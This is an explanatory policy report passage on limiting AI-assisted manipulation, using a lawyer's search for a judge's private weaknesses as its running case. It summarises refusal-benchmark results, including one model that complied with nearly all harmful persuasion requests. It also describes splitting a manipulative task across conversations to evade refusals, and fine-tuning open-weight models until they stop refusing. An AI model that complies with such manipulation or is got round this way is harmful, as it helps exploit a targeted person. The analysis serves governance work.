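AI companies can restrict uses that no law covers, and their rules differ. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, and attempts to profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization. Anthropic's September 2025 policy is narrower on politics, prohibiting deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting while allowing ordinary political writing. Google's December 2024 list of prohibited uses focuses on deception, such as misleading claims about democratic processes, and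 on tracking people without their consent.

All three policies allow a lawyer to summarize a judge's published rulings. OpenAI's wording on private information most closely fits the search for a person's weaknesses. But a usage policy is only a contract, so its effect depends on whether the company notices a breach and whether the model refuses.

Some companies also set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model needs stronger precautions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory threshold at Google DeepMind, intended to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's large study of manipulation is part of the testing that supports this threshold.

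OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling the most dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company judged that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

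The argument for a threshold is that usage rules catch customers one at a time, and a sufficiently manipulative model could cause harm across millions of conversations before anyone noticed a pattern. The advantage of OpenAI's usage rules is that they also cover small cases. Manipulating one judge is a serious injustice, but it falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm and may not reach DeepMind's threshold either. A usage rule therefore matters more than a threshold in a case like the search for Judge Lind's weaknesses.

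A threshold also needs tests that can show when a model has crossed it. King reports that a model's success at manipulation in one field did not predict its success in another, so results from financial decisions are weak evidence about courts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), points out another problem in Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The report found no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively than its predecessor. But the estimated odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and the error bars were too wide to show whether the increase was real. Kowal and colleagues think the model probably was more effective, but the data are also compatible with no change, so a threshold that relies on such a small test gives little warning.

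### Refusing to persuade

The research organization FAR.AI tests whether models agree to persuade people of harmful things. Each model receives an instruction to persuade a user of a statement, followed by the user's own view on the subject. The statements range from harmless preferences about dessert to support for terrorism. An AI grader, following instructions that appear in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), judges only whether the model tried to persuade the user, not whether it succeeded.

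In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published results for three recent models. On clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with only 35%. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, including one that presented the exercise as a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. It attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25% when set to reason longer. The other two models stayed near zero at either setting.

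These results show that a company can train a model to refuse nearly all such requests, and that a new version can refuse fewer of them than an old one. They do not measure profiling. FAR.AI's test classes a request as harmful because of the statement the model is asked to argue for. If a lawyer asks a model to persuade Judge Lind that a contract deadline was binding, that statement is harmless, and the harm would come from using her husband's death to persuade her. A model that refuses every request to promote terrorism could still use his death in this way.

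The user in FAR.AI's test gives an opinion that the model can use in its reply, but the test counts a crude attempt at persuasion the same as a carefully personalized one. To test refusals of harmful profiling, researchers would have to keep the statement harmless and vary the method. For example, they could ask a model to argue the same contract point once from the judge's precedents and once from her bereavement. They should also count how often the model wrongly refuses to argue from the precedents, since a model that refuses every request about judges would get a perfect safety score but be useless to lawyers.

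A user can also get around refusals by dividing the work between conversations. The lawyer could ask for a summary of press coverage of Judge Lind in one conversation, and in another for a moving description of a patient who dies of the same illness as her husband. Each request looks innocent, and only someone who sees both and knows about the case can recognize the plan.

### Limits on memory, inference and logs

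An assistant that remembers its user for years builds up a profile of that person without anyone asking for one. Providers can limit how long it remembers, let users delete entries, and keep the memory away from advertisers and political clients. These limits protect people from the assistant they use themselves, but they don't protect Judge Lind, whose record someone else uploads. Limiting memory also has a drawback, because a user with a nut allergy wants the assistant to remember the allergy.

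Limiting what a model infers about a judge would protect her more. A provider could train the model to analyze her stated reasoning but refuse to guess at her health, grief, sexuality or emotional weak points. This separates legal analysis from personal profiling quite well, because summarizing her rulings on a motion requires none of those guesses. Requests for personal inferences are harder to handle when they have a legitimate purpose. A lawyer who suspects that a judge is biased against immigrants may need to infer a prejudice she has never stated. A negotiator who notices that the other side seems distressed may want to know whether to postpone the meeting. A rule based on purpose would allow both requests, but the model would have to rely on the user's account of that purpose.

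Automatic screening of requests has a base-rate problem, like the one that affects predictions of judges' rulings. Suppose that lawyers make 100,000 requests about judges, of which 100 seek weaknesses to exploit. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and 999 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten flagged requests will be legitimate. That may be tolerable if the provider only asks flagged lawyers about their purpose, but not if it closes their accounts.

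If the provider logs what the lawyer asked and what the model answered, an investigator can later use the logs as evidence of why the lawyer requested a late hearing.

Logs of legal work contain clients' secrets, and the opposing side should not be able to read them just by alleging manipulation. The logs are also a tempting target for theft, since a database of everything lawyers have inferred about judges would itself be a collection of profiles. A reasonable arrangement would be to keep the logs for a limited time and release them only on the order of a judge not involved in the case.

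### Models that anyone can run

All the controls on models depend on the provider running the model. A company that publishes an open-weight model releases the numbers that determine the model's behavior, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately. The company cannot see the requests, suspend a user or take the copy back. The user can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

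This kind of work does not require the most advanced models. The study of French custody rulings used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to extract facts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to exploit information about a seller's lowest price. Running such a model on one's own computers is not a sign of bad intentions, since a law firm can have good reason to do so to keep its clients' documents confidential.

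The law still applies to people who use open-weight models. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems, but the exemption does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited practices, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A campaign that manipulates voters with an open model is therefore as liable as one that pays for a commercial service. However, the manipulation is hard to detect because the only logs are on the campaign's own computers.

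EU lawmakers faced a similar problem in 2026 when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The European Union lists possible precautions, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Which precautions are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

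Lawmakers could write a comparable duty for systems that help users exploit a named person's weaknesses. It would be harder to apply than a duty covering nude images. Software can usually recognize a nude image from the image alone, but a paragraph about a judge's widowhood could come from a manipulator's file, a newspaper profile or a letter of condolence.

### The two requests compared

The table shows how each restriction would apply to the two requests if Judge Lind sat in an EU country. It leaves out the rules on political advertising because they do not apply to court cases.

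| Restriction | Summary of her published rulings | Search for private weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing judges' names from decisions | Blocks outsiders, but not lawyers who already have her rulings | Little effect, since most of the material is elsewhere |
| Protecting private details about judges | No effect | Makes it harder, but misses what is already public |
| A ban like France's | Prohibits it | May miss it if it does not use published decisions |
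| GDPR | Probably allows it | Probably prohibits it, but she may never find out |
| AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation | Allow it | Apply only if someone uses the results, and then only if the other elements are met |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for justice | Do not apply to lawyers' tools | Do not apply to lawyers' tools |
| Limits on what a model will infer | Allow it | Stop open requests, but not divided ones or open-weight models |
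| Disclosure to the other side or the court | Small burden | Deters it if lawyers obey |
| Logs | Small burden, with a risk to confidentiality | Provide evidence afterwards, unless the model runs privately |

Restrictions distinguish the requests best when they are based on the kind of information or on what someone does with it. Restrictions based on the judge's name mostly burden the summary. But the better rules are harder to enforce, because an investigator has to find out what the lawyer inferred and why, whereas anyone can see a published table of named judges.

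Lawyers are easier to regulate than most users of AI because courts can punish them and professional bodies can take away their licenses. A rule of professional conduct against searching for a judge's private weaknesses would apply whichever model the lawyer used, and it would not need a definition of manipulation that covers every industry. Campaign consultants and commercial negotiators often have no such professional body, so protecting voters and the other side in a deal depends more on general law and on the companies that provide the models.
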